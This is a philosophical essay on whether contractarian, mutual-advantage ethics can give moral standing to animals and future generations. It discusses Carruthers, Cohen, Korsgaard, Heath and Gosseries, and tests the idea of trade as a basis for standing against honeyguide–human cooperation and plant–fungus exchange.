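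The species boundary is sharp, but relying on it to protect people may also be risky. Propagandists have often described the people they wanted to kill as vermin, which works partly because their audience thinks vermin don't matter. If animals had some standing, comparing people to rats would do less to excuse killing them. This gives self-interested agents some reason to protect animals too, though perhaps not a strong one.

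The stability argument extends naturally to pets, because people love them. Carruthers rejects this extension for three reasons. First, it would cover only the kinds of animal that people keep as pets. Second, attachment to pets may be a product of some cultures rather than a fixed part of human nature, in which case society could discourage it. Third, people are rarely as attached to pets as to relatives, so they should be able to accept that pets get only the protection given to other private property. He says it would be unreasonable for an owner to take up arms when the state has to put down a dangerous dog, just as it would be unreasonable to kill to save a house condemned for demolition.

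Carruthers imagined officials taking infants for experiments and compensating their families. The right comparison is an official who takes a gentle, healthy dog for a painful experiment and pays its owner, not a case involving a dangerous dog. Many owners would resist, though probably fewer than would fight for a child.

Carruthers also treats exceptions to loving one's family differently from exceptions to keeping pets. Some traditional societies abandoned one of a pair of twins or left old people to die in the snow. He explains these practices by religious belief and extreme hardship, and does not conclude that love of one's family is particular to some cultures. But societies without pets may also have had special reasons, such as being too poor to feed an animal that did no work.

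If attachment decides who has standing, the argument also seems to exclude some children while including some dogs. An orphan whom nobody loves has no relatives to riot, so officials could take him without much danger to the peace. Carruthers might answer that everyone would worry about ending up alone and unprotected. That worry is a good reason to protect lonely old people, but it doesn't extend to orphaned infants, because none of the agents will become one.

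### Bob, Jane and Rosko

According to Carruthers, contractors don't have to consider the threat to stability from violent animal rights activists, because the activists act on moral beliefs. But a man's love for his dog isn't a moral belief, and it can affect what he is willing to agree to. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues that contractors could therefore agree to norms that give some animals moral standing.

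According to Crescenzo, Cohen distinguishes two kinds of direct standing. Those who can take part in the original agreement have primary standing, which animals can't have. A being has secondary standing when one contractor insists on it and another agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Bob, who will make a contract with Jane only if she grants direct moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane agrees and then harms Rosko, she breaks a duty to both Bob and Rosko.

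Rosko owes nobody anything. Carl, a stranger who has agreed to nothing, owes Rosko nothing under this contract, though he may owe it to Bob not to damage Bob's property. Bob may not owe Rosko anything either, because the contract as described binds only Jane. Cohen accepts that secondary standing holds only in relation to particular people. But if standing should give every moral agent a reason, according to the encyclopedia's entry on moral status, then Rosko has standing only if everyone, including Bob, has joined the contract.

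One might suspect that Jane owes her duty to Bob rather than to Rosko. Suppose Bob gets bored with Rosko and tells Jane she can do what she likes to the dog. If she owed the duty only to Bob, he could release her from it, just as he could excuse her from returning a book. If she owes it to Rosko, Bob's permission isn't enough to release her, and Rosko can't give permission. The same question arises if Bob dies while the contract is in force.

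Cohen can point to ordinary arrangements that work this way. A grandmother may leave money with a trustee for her grandson. The trustee has a duty only because she set up the trust, but owes that duty to the boy, who may be too young to know about it. In the same way, Jane can owe a duty to Rosko because of her contract with Bob. If she breaks Rosko's leg, paying Bob for his distress would still leave the dog lame, so it seems right that she owes Rosko a visit to the vet.

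For a contractarian, Jane's reason to spare Rosko is the same kind of reason she has to keep her promises to Bob, namely what she gains from Bob. Her self-interest therefore can't show that Rosko's standing is less real than Bob's. Rosko's standing does depend on Bob's request, whereas Bob has standing because he is able to cooperate.

This makes it hard to see why such an agreement couldn't give moral standing to an object as well as to a dog like Rosko. Bob might be just as fond of his vintage car and insist that Jane give it moral standing. If she agrees, she has a duty to Bob not to scratch it, but hardly anyone would say she owes the car something for its own sake. Cohen could reply that only a being whose life can go well or badly can be owed anything. That restriction is sensible, but it means that Rosko's capacity for well-being explains part of his standing, and he had that capacity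 before Bob and Jane met.

The proposal also requires contractors who care about others. Many contractarians rule this out, and the encyclopedia entry gives one reason, which is Susan Dimock's worry that people may be exploited through their concern for others. Suppose Bob and Jane can earn an extra 100 a week by working together, and would otherwise split it equally. Leaving Rosko alone costs Jane 1 a week, and Bob would give up to 30 a week to keep him safe. Jane could agree in return for 1 a week, but if she knows how Bob feels, she can hold out for nearly 30.

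If Rosko already had standing, Jane would have no right to charge for leaving him alone. Gauthier's rule against improving one's position by making others worse off might stop her, since hurting Rosko hurts Bob. But the rule would protect Rosko as something Bob cares about, just as it would protect the car.

### A stray dog and a farmed pig

Julia Tanner argues that secondary standing is unsatisfactory even if it is direct. In the abstract of a 2013 paper, she calls this account "counterintuitive and fragile". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her objection is that such standing depends on what the contractors happen to prefer, so they may protect only certain kinds of animal, and only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests.

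Suppose a stray that looks just like Rosko sleeps behind the market. Bob has never seen it and asks for nothing on its behalf. Under their agreement, Jane may kick the stray but not Rosko, although a kick would hurt both dogs equally. Bob could bargain for all dogs, and people who love one dog often care about others. But the stray would be protected only as long as they cared enough to give something up for it.

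A farmed pig is worse off than a pet dog because the people who deal with it want to kill it. In an imaginary village, 90 people would each pay 5 a year to keep pork cheap, and the other 10 would each pay 20 to give pigs enough room to turn round. If the outcome depends on the total each side would pay, the majority wins by 450 to 200. If someone then invents a good bean sausage and cheap pork becomes worth only 2 a year to each of the 90, the minority wins by 200 to 180, and the pigs gain standing though nothing about them has changed.

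Cohen accepts much of this. He says the terms can change as contractors and their circumstances change, and that an animal gets no protection if its advocates have too little bargaining power. His example is the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. He says people may owe it nothing directly, so torturing one would at most wrong other human beings. Its saliva produces compounds useful for treating diabetes, so contractors might still forbid people to destroy Gila monsters without good reason, much as a law protects a medicinal plant.

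Crescenzo reports Cohen's answer to the worry that only favoured animals will benefit. Cohen claims only that contractarianism can include some animals, and one protected dog is enough to show this. He also holds that secondary standing can be as demanding as primary standing, since contractors might insist that animals have room to move and chances to play, as well as freedom from cruelty. Cohen (2016) argues further in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that many animals can have enough standing to require what we ordinarily call decent treatment.

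All this may be true of a society in which many people love animals, and it is a reply to the claim that contractarians can never include an animal. But Tanner's objection remains, because a dog could still lose its protection when its owner dies. Eriksson raised the same problem for disabled children who outlive their parents.

### Cruelty and the factory farm

Carruthers agrees that cruelty to animals is wrong, so his view may still give the pig some protection. He rejects the suggestion that cruelty is wrong because it upsets animal lovers, using the example of Astrid, a rich woman who leaves the solar system for good in a private rocket. She takes a cat with her and, out of boredom, uses it as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, but what she does is still wrong.

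Carruthers's explanation is that the act shows Astrid to be cruel, and that cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to be cruel to other humans. The agents would want everyone to develop kindness, since anyone may need help from a stranger. A kind person who sees an animal in pain acts for the animal's sake. But on Carruthers's view, people should be kind because of how kindness affects humans.

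This makes the wrongness of cruelty to animals depend on local habits. Carruthers thinks that kindness to animals and kindness to people go together in Western countries partly because parents teach kindness by telling children not to pull the cat's whiskers. In a society without such habits, he says, someone who slowly strangled a dog to improve the taste of its meat would not be displaying cruelty. The dog would suffer just as much there, and many people will think its suffering is what makes the act wrong.

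In his 1992 book, Carruthers denied that his view condemns factory farming. His arguments against cruelty to animals there were the one from upset animal lovers, which he later dropped, and the one from character. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail replies that if these arguments forbid any cruelty to animals, they also condemn factory farming. He doesn't defend the arguments. He also adopts Carruthers's concession that the benefits of factory farming, such as cheaper meat, may be trivial.

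Carruthers said that animal lovers could object only to suffering they couldn't avoid seeing. In his view, one could tell people upset by what happens on farms the same thing as people upset by others' private sex lives: "If it upsets you, don't think about it." Boonin-Vail answers that some people do think about it and can't help being upset. An agent behind the veil doesn't know whether he will be one of them or someone who slightly prefers meat sauce to tomato sauce, so he will choose the rule that avoids the greater loss. The same reasoning permits private homosexual sex, because gay people would lose far more from a ban than others would gain.

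Carruthers had argued that farm workers don't have cruel characters, because they act to earn a living, which is no trivial motive. Boonin-Vail points out that people usually choose between jobs, not between a job and starvation. Where there is no other work, the agents can still ask whether such jobs should exist. People who only want wages would be as happy with a different job, and only someone who particularly wanted to hurt animals would miss the old one.

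Shoppers have an even weaker excuse. Someone who buys meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne gains a little pleasure or convenience, and would usually have eaten well either way. Boonin-Vail accepts that the shopper might be unable to hurt an animal himself, but a man who hires someone to murder his wife might also be unable to kill her himself. Paying someone to do a thing can reveal the same indifference as doing it, Boonin-Vail argues, though he doesn't claim that buying meat is as bad as hiring a killer.

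Carruthers could answer that buying lasagne doesn't suggest someone is a danger to other people. Millions of people who eat factory-farmed meat are kind to their neighbours, and the agents care about indifference to animals only if it leads to indifference to people. In the later essay, he cites an officer of a British animal welfare charity who told him that people who are cruel to animals are also likely to be cruel to humans. Even if that is true of people who torture cats, it is little evidence about people who buy meat.

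This is the best reply available to him, but it fits badly with another of his examples. A doctor in a hotel bar sees a man collapse and goes on sipping her martini, knowing that dozens of other doctors will help him. She causes no harm, but Carruthers still says she acts wrongly because she is callous. If indifference is a flaw even when it doesn't affect the outcome, he needs to explain why a shopper's indifference to the pig isn't a flaw too. He can say that the doctor was indifferent to a human being, but then he can no longer treat kindness to people and kindness to animals as a single virtue, which is how he explained why burning a cat is wrong.

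Boonin-Vail also concludes that either animals and humans who aren't rational agents both have moral standing, or neither group does. Carruthers says infants really have standing because rational agents have good reason to adopt rules that give it to them, even though that reason is the agents' own benefit. But the agents also benefit when people care about animals for the animals' sake, so they have reason to want that too. Carruthers calls the resulting belief that animals have standing an illusion. Boonin-Vail argues that if it is, the standing of infants is an illusion too.

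### One theory for people and another for animals

A contractarian could avoid these difficulties by limiting the contract to dealings between people and adding a separate principle for animals. Robert Nozick discusses a view like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It forbids sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, and it allows people to harm an animal only if the benefits to people or other animals are greater than the animal's loss.

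On this view, the stray has the same protection as Rosko, because a kick would hurt either dog and Jane would gain almost nothing from it. Bob doesn't have to bargain for either dog. People can still owe each other fair terms while owing animals only concern for their welfare.

The pig's position is less clear. A sow that spends months in a crate too narrow to turn round in loses far more than any shopper gains from slightly cheaper bacon. But she may produce enough piglets to supply hundreds of shoppers, and a utilitarian adds their gains together. The principle also allows a vet to kill a healthy stray if its organs would save two other dogs. Nozick himself suspected that it protects animals too little.

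It is also unclear which part of the theory covers Clara, the woman with a severe intellectual disability who can't take part in a bargain. If the contract covers only those who can make agreements, she falls under the principle for animals, and others could sacrifice her whenever the total benefit was large enough. If it covers all humans, the theorist has to explain why being human matters, and so faces the argument from marginal cases again. Adding the second principle also means admitting that some duties don't come from agreement, which is a large concession for anyone who hoped to derive all of morality from mutual advantage.

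### Duties to those who cannot bind us

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, tries to include animals without a second principle. Kant thought that people have duties only to beings who can obligate them, as two citizens bind each other by making laws together. In a 2004 lecture, *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard agrees that a dog can't take part in making moral laws. But she argues that who makes a law and whom it protects are separate questions, which is close to Baier's point about children's rights.

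That shows only that rational beings could make laws that protect animals, and Carruthers would ask why they should. Korsgaard answers that people already treat their own needs as reasons for others to act. A woman who is freezing thinks that her need for shelter gives other people a reason to let her in. She wants warmth because she is a living creature who suffers in the cold, not because she can reason. Korsgaard argues that the woman is therefore treating the good of a creature who can suffer as something that matters. A dog shivering on the same doorstep can suffer too, so to be consistent she must accept that its good also matters.

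A stricter Kantian could reply that the woman's warmth matters because she, a rational being, has chosen it, while the dog has made no such choice. But if she becomes delirious with cold and can no longer choose rationally, it is hard to believe that her need for shelter stops mattering until she recovers. Her suffering seems to be enough to make that need matter, and the dog is suffering too.

Korsgaard's argument won't convince everyone, because Gauthier's bargainer never claims that his needs give other people reasons. He says only that he wants shelter and will offer something for it, so he can ignore the dog without being inconsistent. But this also means that if he has nothing to offer and the householder shuts the door, he can't complain that she has ignored a reason to let him in.

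If Korsgaard is right, Jane owed it to Rosko not to kick him even before she met Bob, and she owes the same to the stray. Bob can still bargain for more. He might get Jane to promise to walk Rosko every evening while Bob is in hospital, which she doesn't have to do for every dog in town.

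## Future generations

People born 300 years from now will be able to bargain as well as anyone alive today, but they can't trade with us because we will all be dead by then. A dog, by contrast, can't bargain because of the kind of mind it has. Much of what we do can help or hurt future people, but they can't help or hurt us. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt, 2015) quotes Rawls as writing, "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us."

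The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* claims that people in the distant future can't benefit us, but only on views where a person's well-being depends at least partly on her own perspective. On other views, a composer might be better off if orchestras still play her music in 300 years. But she can't get those performances in exchange for treating the musicians well, since they will presumably play her music only if they like it.

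### Barry's argument from mutual advantage

In a 1978 essay that Brandstedt discusses, Brian Barry observed that if justice requires Hume's conditions, such as moderate scarcity and a degree of equality, "things look black for future generations". People will probably stay moderately selfish, but scarcity may one day become extreme. Equality between us and our successors is impossible because of "time's arrow", which means that we can affect them but they cannot affect us.

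If rules of justice bind people only because everyone they bind gains from them, a rule against ruining the soil can't bind us for the sake of people in 300 years, because following it would burden us and benefit them. These people are in one way worse off than Hume's powerless creatures, who might someday acquire a weapon, because they could never threaten us whatever weapons they had.

Barry rejects Hume's conditions of justice, above all the condition of equality, rather than conclude that we owe future people nothing. He argues that a follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud, the Sioux chief who asked for justice, that justice had no place between his people and the whites because the whites' rifles were better than his people's bows. In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* (1997), Barry starts from the fundamental equality of all people and holds that nobody should be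 worse off because of circumstances they aren't responsible for. Nobody chooses when to be born, so he concludes that it is unjust to leave later people a planet with fewer opportunities than we have.

Some contractarians accept the conclusion that Barry found intolerable. Eggers reports that the German philosopher Peter Stemmer thinks contractarian morality gives future generations no protection. Gauthier excluded the unborn too, but he argued that self-interest gives us reason to consider later generations.

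### Cooperation between generations that overlap

Gauthier's argument starts from the fact that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with both older and younger people. The younger ones will later deal with people not yet born, and so on, which links us to people we will never meet.

Suppose everyone lives through two periods, youth and old age, and there is one young person for every old one. A young person who looks after an old one gives up 1 unit of well-being. The old person gains 3, because a frail person benefits more from help than a healthy person loses by giving it. Over a lifetime, each person gives up 1 and gains 3, so everyone ends up 2 units better off than if the old had to manage alone.

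A young person would do even better if she kept her 1 unit and still received 3 later. To prevent this, the young can agree to support only those old people who supported the old in their own youth. If she refuses, she then keeps 1 unit but loses the 3 she would have received later. The rule must excuse people who refused to support someone who had broken it. Otherwise, after a single violation, each generation would refuse to support the one before it.

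Joseph Heath, a philosopher who defends this reply, calls the arrangement indirect reciprocity because people don't have to repay the person who helped them. His main example is retirement. Heath (2025) writes in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* that many people in developed countries give up only about 20 per cent of their earnings while working and expect about 18 years of retirement. Their savings are claims on goods that younger people will produce. Younger people could refuse to honour those claims, for example by letting inflation wipe out the savings.

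Kevin Sauvé objected that if each generation saves for the next only when earlier generations have saved, nobody will ever start. Heath (1997), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, answers by treating the problem as a game that continues from one generation to the next. In Heath's example, the first young people to support the old give up 1 unit and get 3 back if the next generation supports them in turn, so they have a reason to start even though nobody did before them.

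Cooperation would break down if people knew which generation would be the last. The young members of that generation would give up 1 and get nothing back, so they would refuse. The generation before would expect this and refuse too, and so would each earlier generation, back to the present. Heath notes that cooperation can survive if nobody knows when the end will come. In the example, a young person still expects to gain if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the next generation will support her.

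Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how cooperation between generations can break down, and relates this to real population trends. If each generation is half the size of the one before, two old people share the support of one young person. Each receives 1.5 instead of 3 and, having given 1 when young, is only 0.5 better off over a lifetime. If each generation is a third the size of the one before, people get back only what they gave.

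So far, the chain only moves help from the young to the old, so it gives us no reason to leave anything to people born in 300 years. Gauthier answers that the young can demand something in return for their support. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates this with a family. A daughter knows that a nephew not yet born will look after her in old age only if he has 10,000 pounds in the bank. Unless her father sets that money aside, she will save it herself instead of looking after him. If paying for care would cost the father more than 10,000 pounds, he does better to provide for the nephew, even though their lives will never overlap.

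Heath applies the same idea to natural resources. Suppose we adopt a policy that will make cooperation pointless for everyone after a certain date. The last young people before that date will have no reason to support the old, because nobody will support them when they grow old. The generation before will expect this and so will have no reason to support its own elders. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the one that would have supported us. Heath concludes that adopting the policy would be irrational for us.

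Arrhenius doubts that we can rely on this kind of backward reasoning, because it also seems to prove that a professor can't give a surprise exam next week. The exam can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning the students would expect it, and once they have ruled out Friday they can rule out Thursday, and so on. But students know that the professor can surprise them. It is similarly hard to believe that a nurse today would abandon a patient because pensions will collapse in 2300.

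### Harm that arrives after everyone who could retaliate is dead

Even if the backward reasoning is sound, it doesn't protect future people from every serious harm. Suppose we bury toxic waste in cheap drums that will leak after 200 years. Safe disposal would lower the well-being of each of us by 1 unit. The leak will make everyone alive at the time ill and lower their well-being by 10 units each, whether or not they support the old.

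The people alive when the drums leak will still gain 2 units by keeping the chain going, so they will have no reason to break it. If they broke it in protest, they would hurt the old people of their own time, who didn't bury the waste. Everyone who could retaliate by withholding support from us will die before the drums leak. Self-interest therefore favours the cheap drums, although each later person loses ten times what each of us saves.

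Arrhenius makes this point with a cornfield that four generations farm together. A fertiliser increases the harvest now but, 80 years after the start, makes the soil useless for 20 years. Everyone who used the fertiliser is dead by then. Someone who joins just before the soil fails gets 22 units over her life if she cooperates, compared with 27 if nobody had used the fertiliser. If she stops cooperating, she gets at most 14. The fertiliser has already reduced her total by 5 units, and refusing to cooperate would reduce it by at least another 8.

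He calculates that when four generations are alive at once, the damage can last for two periods without ending cooperation. In Heath's own version, with eight generations, it can last for six. The damage can even be permanent if later people are still slightly better off cooperating than not. In the example of support for the old, we could permanently reduce the gain in old age from 3 units to 1.1, and everyone would still have a selfish reason to keep contributing 1.

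Heath's reasoning gives us a reason to avoid a disaster that ends cooperation for ever, but no reason to avoid a leak that makes millions of people ill while leaving their pensions intact. This distinction is strange, because what matters to the victims is how badly the leak hurts them.

A defender could imagine a stricter custom, in which the young support only those old people who have not buried dangerous waste or left earlier waste in the ground. Such a custom might last, because anyone who ignored it would lose 3 units in old age. But self-interested people who will die before the leak have no reason to adopt it, since the ordinary custom gives them the same support while requiring less of them. Vanderschraaf's rules for sharing with people who can't contribute had the same weakness.

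Heath suggests choosing between possible arrangements by asking what all the generations would agree to in an imaginary bargain. Arrhenius replies that our duties would then rest on the imaginary bargain, and that contractarians could no longer claim to derive them from self-interest. This seems right, because the people in the bargain can refuse us, which real future people can't do.

Heath says that his argument rules out policies of depletion because of people's self-interest and the expected behaviour of later generations, not because anyone has an obligation to posterity. So even where the argument works, it supports only the incentive claim.

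We might protect future people out of affection even when self-interest gives us no reason to. Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing principles behind his veil of ignorance would care about their descendants. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, starts by assuming that we have no obligations to future people, but proposes that we have duties regarding them, which we owe to living people who care about their children's future.

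This is derived standing, and it has the same weakness as the agreement that protected Bob's dog. As Barry objected to Rawls, it extends justice only as far as people care. If a generation is 30 years, someone born 300 years from now will have up to 1,024 ancestors in our generation, none of whom will ever know who she is. Most people probably care too little about a descendant ten generations away to pay for better drums.

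### Passing on what earlier generations gave us

A different argument looks backwards. We inherited roads, vaccines and languages from people we can't repay, so perhaps we should repay them by giving something to the people who come next. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, distinguishes three models of reciprocity between generations:

- Descending reciprocity: We owe the next generation something because we received something from the previous one, and we must pass on at least as much as we inherited.
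- Ascending reciprocity: Each generation supports the one before it, as workers do when their contributions pay for current pensions.
- Double reciprocity: Two generations exchange benefits directly, as when parents raise children who later look after them.

Gosseries thinks only the descending model applies directly to the environment. Its advantage is that it can explain duties to people who will never do anything for us. It also gives us a reason not to use the cheap drums, since a poisoned valley is worth less than the clean one we inherited. But Gosseries includes technology and institutions in what a generation passes on, so we might claim that better medicine makes up for poisoning the valley.

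It isn't obvious why receiving a benefit should create a debt to someone other than the giver. If a stranger pays for your coffee, you may feel like paying for the next customer's, but you don't owe the next customer a coffee. Gosseries suggests that a generation that passes nothing on is like a passenger who rides a train without a ticket, because it takes advantage of the sacrifices of everyone before it.

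The comparison explains some of the indignation people feel toward a generation that wastes its inheritance. But a passenger chooses to board the train and knows there is a fare, while nobody chooses to be born into a world with roads. The railway also needs fares to cover its costs, and our ancestors need nothing from us. A defender could say that our ancestors passed things on expecting us to do the same, as a grandmother might leave a ring to stay in the family. But then, as Gosseries points out, the debt is to the dead, and not everyone believes that the dead exist in a sense that would allow us to owe them anything. He thinks this makes such a debt a poor basis for policy in a state that is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' beliefs.

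The descending model also has a problem with the first generation. It received nothing from anyone, so under this model it owed nothing to its children and could have squandered whatever it found. The problem extends to later generations because, as Gosseries notes, each can be seen as the first with respect to the goods it invents or discovers. Under this model, a generation that developed a new antibiotic would have no duty to pass on the formula.

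Under the descending model, a generation that inherited very little would also owe very little. If our parents had poisoned the valley, the model would let us hand it on in the same condition, even if we could clean it cheaply. *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (Gosseries 2009) also examines how far each model adjusts to changes in population. A generation that inherits 100 wells and passes on 100 wells has done what the descending model requires, but if the next generation is twice as large, each person has half as much water.

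Gosseries adds that many people think reciprocity can't explain what we owe someone with multiple congenital disabilities. If they are right, reciprocity probably isn't the whole explanation of our duties to future people either. It may still strengthen those duties, since people who have benefited from others' restraint have less excuse for not showing restraint themselves.

### What the inability to trade reveals about future people

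In the other cases, someone who accepts the necessity claim could point to a trait that prevents the excluded beings from trading as equals. Trout have simple minds, Hume's creatures are weak, and Clara can't understand an agreement. But people born in 300 years will have minds and bodies like ours. The only reason they can't trade with us is that they aren't alive yet.

A defender of the necessity claim might answer that such a person counts as able to trade because she could trade in different circumstances, like the islanders whom no ship has reached. But trade was supposed to matter because each side gains from dealing fairly with the other, and we can't gain anything from people who will live after we are dead. The defender must either find another reason to think these people matter or accept that whether others may poison a person depends on when she is born.

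We can wrong people who don't exist yet. Suppose a builder uses bad concrete in a school, and ten years later the roof falls on a class of six-year-olds. The builder has wronged those children, even though none of them existed when he mixed the concrete. So someone who defends the trade requirement can't exclude future people on the grounds that nobody can owe anything to someone who doesn't exist yet.

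The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. A large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people a policy harms might never have existed without it. That makes it hard to say the policy left them worse off. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks we have duties to future people, but it doesn't support the claim that a being must be able to trade with us before it counts, because it would arise even if future people could trade with us.

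The remaining question is how much we owe future generations. Reglitz argues in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational justice* that we owe distant generations more than a bare minimum, and that justice therefore can't depend on whether we share practices such as cooperation with them. Someone who ties fair shares to reciprocity might accept a duty not to poison future people and still deny that they are entitled to an equal share of the world's resources. But Lister's distinction between being unwilling and unable to reciprocate counts against that position, because people born in 300 years will have had no opportunity to do their part for us and so can't have refused.

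## Honeyguides and farm animals: exchange without agreement

The greater honeyguide is a brown African bird slightly larger than a sparrow. Unlike people born 300 years from now, it regularly exchanges things with us, although it can't make an agreement. It is therefore a good test of the sufficiency claim, that we owe moral consideration to any being we can trade with.

Honeyguides eat beeswax and know where wild bees nest, but the bees can sting them to death. People can calm the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but have trouble finding it. A honey-hunter calls, a honeyguide chatters in reply, and the hunter follows it from tree to tree until it falls silent near a nest. He takes the honey, and the bird eats wax he leaves behind. Mongabay's *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (2025) reports that about 500 honey-hunters in the Niassa Special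 Reserve collect 14,000 litres a year with the birds' help. That harvest was worth more than $40,000 in 2023, in a place where most people live on less than $2 a day.

### What the birds respond to

Yao honey-hunters in Niassa attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call specifically or to any similarly loud sound. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Claire Spottiswoode walked with two Yao hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a loudspeaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recordings were of the honey-hunting call, a Yao person saying words such as his own name, or a dove.

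A honeyguide joined about two thirds of the searches that used the call, a quarter of those that used words and a third of those that used the dove. The call raised the chance of finding a nest from 17 to 54 per cent. Of the 97 bird-led hunts that the team recorded, 73 led to at least one nest.

These results left open whether honeyguides are born preferring that sound. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, compared Niassa in Mozambique with the Kidero Hills in Tanzania, where Hadza hunters whistle to the birds instead. At both sites they played the Yao call, the Hadza whistle or a man calling his own name, and recorded how often a bird began to guide. They made 77 walks of 15 minutes in Niassa and 75 of 30 minutes in the Kidero Hills, where bees and honeyguides are scarcer.

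| Sound played | Tanzania (Hadza area) | Mozambique (Yao area) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| A man's name | 26.1% | 50% |

The birds at each site preferred the local call, probably because they had learned that people there use it when they want honey. Differences in how well the calls carried in each landscape don't explain the preference, since all the sounds faded at about the same rate in both places.

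Spottiswoode and Wood didn't count nests in this second experiment, but they calculate from earlier figures on Hadza hunting that a man who whistles there should find 2.8 nests an hour, compared with 1.2 if he used the Yao call. Hunters therefore have a reason to make the sound the birds know, and the birds have a reason to answer it. Nobody has to propose or accept these terms. Similarly, most people would keep driving on the same side of the road as everyone else even if no law required it.

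### Whether this is trade

The honeyguide and the hunter each end up better off than if the other had stayed away. But trade also requires each side to expect a gain, and it's harder to say whether the bird does.

Honeyguides hatch in the nests of other species, and they try to guide people within weeks of leaving those nests, even in regions where people rarely follow. A young bird's first attempt therefore can't depend on having received wax for guiding. But Spottiswoode and Wood report that dealings with people can strengthen or weaken the habit, and their results suggest that the birds learn whose calls are worth answering. An experienced honeyguide that ignores a stranger's call and answers a local one has at least a simple form of expectation, so it trades with people if trade requires no more than that.

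What honeyguides get in return for guiding people varies a good deal. Yao hunters leave wax for the bird and sometimes set it out on a bed of leaves. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) reports that honeyguides increased the rate at which Hadza men found nests by 560 per cent and helped them get 8 to 10 per cent of all their food. The Hadza didn't actively repay the birds, and hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep them hungry so that they would guide again.

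The birds still cooperate with the Hadza, as their response to the whistle shows. Brian Wood, who led the Hadza study, says in *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey* (2014) that "cooperation can persist even when one party manipulates the other." The Hadza give the birds so little because they value the exchange. They burn the comb so that the birds will keep guiding them.

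Yao hunters believe that a honeyguide left without a reward will show them fewer nests and lead them to dangerous animals instead, which might explain why they give the birds more. In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) tested the belief about dangerous animals. Of the 108 guided hunts they recorded in 2018, three ended at snakes and one at a dead mammal. This didn't happen more often after hunters had found a nest and left the bird without wax. The comparison rested on only 11 hunts, and the team couldn't be sure that the same bird was involved each time, but they think the birds probably mistook the location.

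If they are right, the bird probably can't make a hunter feel the effects of its resentment in the way Hume required for justice. It may still get more wax because people think it leads them to snakes in revenge, but its moral standing can't depend on that mistake.

### Exchange between plants and fungi

A honeyguide has a mind of some kind, but some exchanges that biologists describe as trade involve no mind on either side. These exchanges are a problem for anyone who thinks exchange is enough for moral standing.

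Most land plants have arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi growing in their roots. The fungus supplies phosphorus from the soil, and the plant supplies sugars and fats. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes experiments in which the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether each side supplies more to partners that supply more in return. They grew barrel clover, a relative of alfalfa, with three species of fungus, one of which was known to pass on more phosphorus than the others. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavier form of carbon to trace where the carbon went. More of the heavier carbon ended up in the fungus that passed on more phosphorus.

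To test whether clover simply favours one species regardless of what it supplies, the team grew roots and fungi in divided dishes and gave phosphorus to some samples of a fungus but not to others of the same species. In the more cooperative species, the samples with phosphorus received more carbon from the roots. In a less cooperative species, extra phosphorus made no such difference, apparently because that fungus stored much of it in a form the plant couldn't use. Roots with more sugar also received more phosphorus from the fungi.

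Later work has extended the comparison with markets. Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, labelled phosphorus with glowing particles and divided it between two patches that a single fungus could reach. When one patch held 90 per cent of the phosphorus, the fungus transferred more to the root than when the patches were equal. It also moved phosphorus from the rich patch to the poor one, where it grew more for each unit it passed to the root. A merchant profits similarly by shipping grain to a town with a shortage. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* reports a constant rate of exchange between carbon and phosphorus across several fungal strains on the same host plant.

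Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, accept that partners can respond to what they receive, but think researchers have not yet shown that a plant keeps or drops each connection with a fungus according to what that connection supplies. They also note that their metaphors, such as "invitation", do not imply intention. But a theory that bases moral standing on mutual gain doesn't require intention, and both sides do often gain.

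The sufficiency claim is about beings that we can trade with, and the fungus trades with the clover rather than with us. But people have similar arrangements. A baker feeds flour and water to her sourdough starter, and the yeast in it makes her bread rise. The yeast multiplies faster than it would have without her, and she sells more loaves. If mutual gain were enough for moral standing, she would owe the yeast moral consideration and would have to take its death into account before baking the bread.

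### Limiting the claim to beings with interests or agency

Yeast doesn't trade under this definition, because it doesn't expect anything. But if we exclude yeast for this reason, then exchange alone doesn't give a being standing, and the being must also have a mind.

A defender can say explicitly that trade gives standing only to beings with interests, meaning beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. That would include the honeyguide but not the yeast. To see how much trade matters to standing, we can compare two beings with similar interests, only one of which trades. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* notes that Africa has 17 species of honeyguide and that researchers have confirmed cooperation with people in only one. Suppose a boy with a catapult breaks the wing of a greater honeyguide, then does the same to a honeyguide from a species that has never led anyone to honey.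 Both birds are in pain, and it would be strange to say that he has wronged only the first.

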